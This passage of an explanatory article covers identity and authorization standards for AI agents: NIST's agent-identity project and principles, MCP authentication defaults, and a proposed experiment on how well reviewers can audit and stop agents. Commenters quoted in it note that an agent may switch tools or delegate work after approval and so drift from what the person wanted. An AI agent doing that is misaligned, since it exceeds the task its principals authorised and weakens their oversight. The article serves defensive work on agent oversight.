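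A new protocol won't help with servers whose developers never turn authentication on. Padilla argues that this is mainly a problem of defaults, because the quickest way to create a server produces one that anyone can call. Padilla compares this to early versions of the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which also accepted network connections without a login, and proposes making OAuth the default for remote servers, so that developers would have to switch it off deliberately. MCP directories should also show what authentication each server uses. Both changes seem likely to protect more people than a better token format would, and neither requires a new standard.

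### What has NIST decided?

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems with commercial products and publishes guides to them. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed to do this for agent identity. They were considering six standards, which could divide the work in Ana's example as follows:

| Candidate | What it would do for Ana's assistant |
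|---|---|
| MCP | Carry its tool calls |
| OAuth 2.0 or 2.1 | Issue tokens that grant it access |
| OpenID Connect | Tell a service that Ana has logged in |
| SPIFFE and its software, SPIRE | Prove which program is running |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove its record across systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decide whether to allow a call from a graph of users, objects, their attributes and policies |

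The paper limited the first phase to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. It left out external agents from untrusted sources, where the case for DIDs is strongest.

The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract for a November talk, reports more than 600 formal responses. That total indicates wide interest but not how many respondents preferred existing standards. NIST's August post, which draws on the comments, favors existing standards. It names OAuth and SPIFFE as mechanisms that companies can use now and says that emerging standards can build on them. NIST is less confident about consumers, who may give an agent their password, and argues that for them the secure method also has to be the easy one.

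Some commenters on the post disagreed. One wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Another pointed out that an agent may switch tools or pass work on after someone has approved the task, so each step can be valid while the work drifts from what the person wanted. Custom keys have the same limits, so neither problem favors bespoke credentials.

In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October it published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the person it works for but traceable to whoever started it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and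 the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles cover consumers as well as enterprises, a wider scope than NIST had in February.

NIST also accepts that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten principles, Biometric Update reports. The agency therefore supports extending existing standards but doesn't claim they are sufficient.

The principles are to guide demonstrations and eventually a full practice guide, but by mid-November 2026 NCCoE hadn't formally decided what to build. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described a "potential" project and invited comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.) A demonstration could show that the standards work together in commercial products. It won't show whether they are easier to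 oversee than a bespoke system unless NIST also builds one and gives both to reviewers.

### What would a fair comparison measure?

Zhou and colleagues looked for security flaws, as did Padilla, while Skverer counted credential types. None of them measured whether a reviewer could find an agent with too much access, stop it or explain what it had done, so their results can't settle whether standard patterns improve oversight.

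Simply comparing companies that use OAuth with companies that don't would be misleading. A company that can afford a good identity system probably also has more security staff, keeps better logs and trains its auditors. An experiment could avoid this by giving reviewers the same simulated company, agents and incidents, and changing only how the agents get access:

| | Broad permissions | Narrow, readable permissions |
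|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Custom gateway | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The researchers would randomly assign each reviewer to one version and build all four with equal care. Without the separate columns, comparing a narrow OAuth permission with an API key that grants full access would seem to show that the standard helps, even if the narrower permission explained the whole difference.

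Each reviewer would then do four tasks, each with an answer that the researchers know:

- List every agent that can change the finance folder. The score is the share of agents found and the time taken.
- Find the permissions that an agent doesn't need. The researchers would plant some in advance.
- Stop one agent without disturbing the others. The score is the time until its last successful call.
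- Explain how a wrong invoice got into the folder, including which agent saved it and for whom.

Reviewers with OAuth might list and stop agents faster, especially across many services. It is harder to predict whether they would be better at finding unnecessary permissions, because OAuth lets services define scopes as broadly as they like. If versions 2 and 4 both did much better than versions 1 and 3, companies should work on the permissions before replacing the credentials.

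The researchers should run the experiment with three services and again with 30, since a custom system that does better in the small test may do worse in the large one. They should also choose reviewers who have never met the gateway's programmers, because auditors often review a system after the people who could explain it have left.
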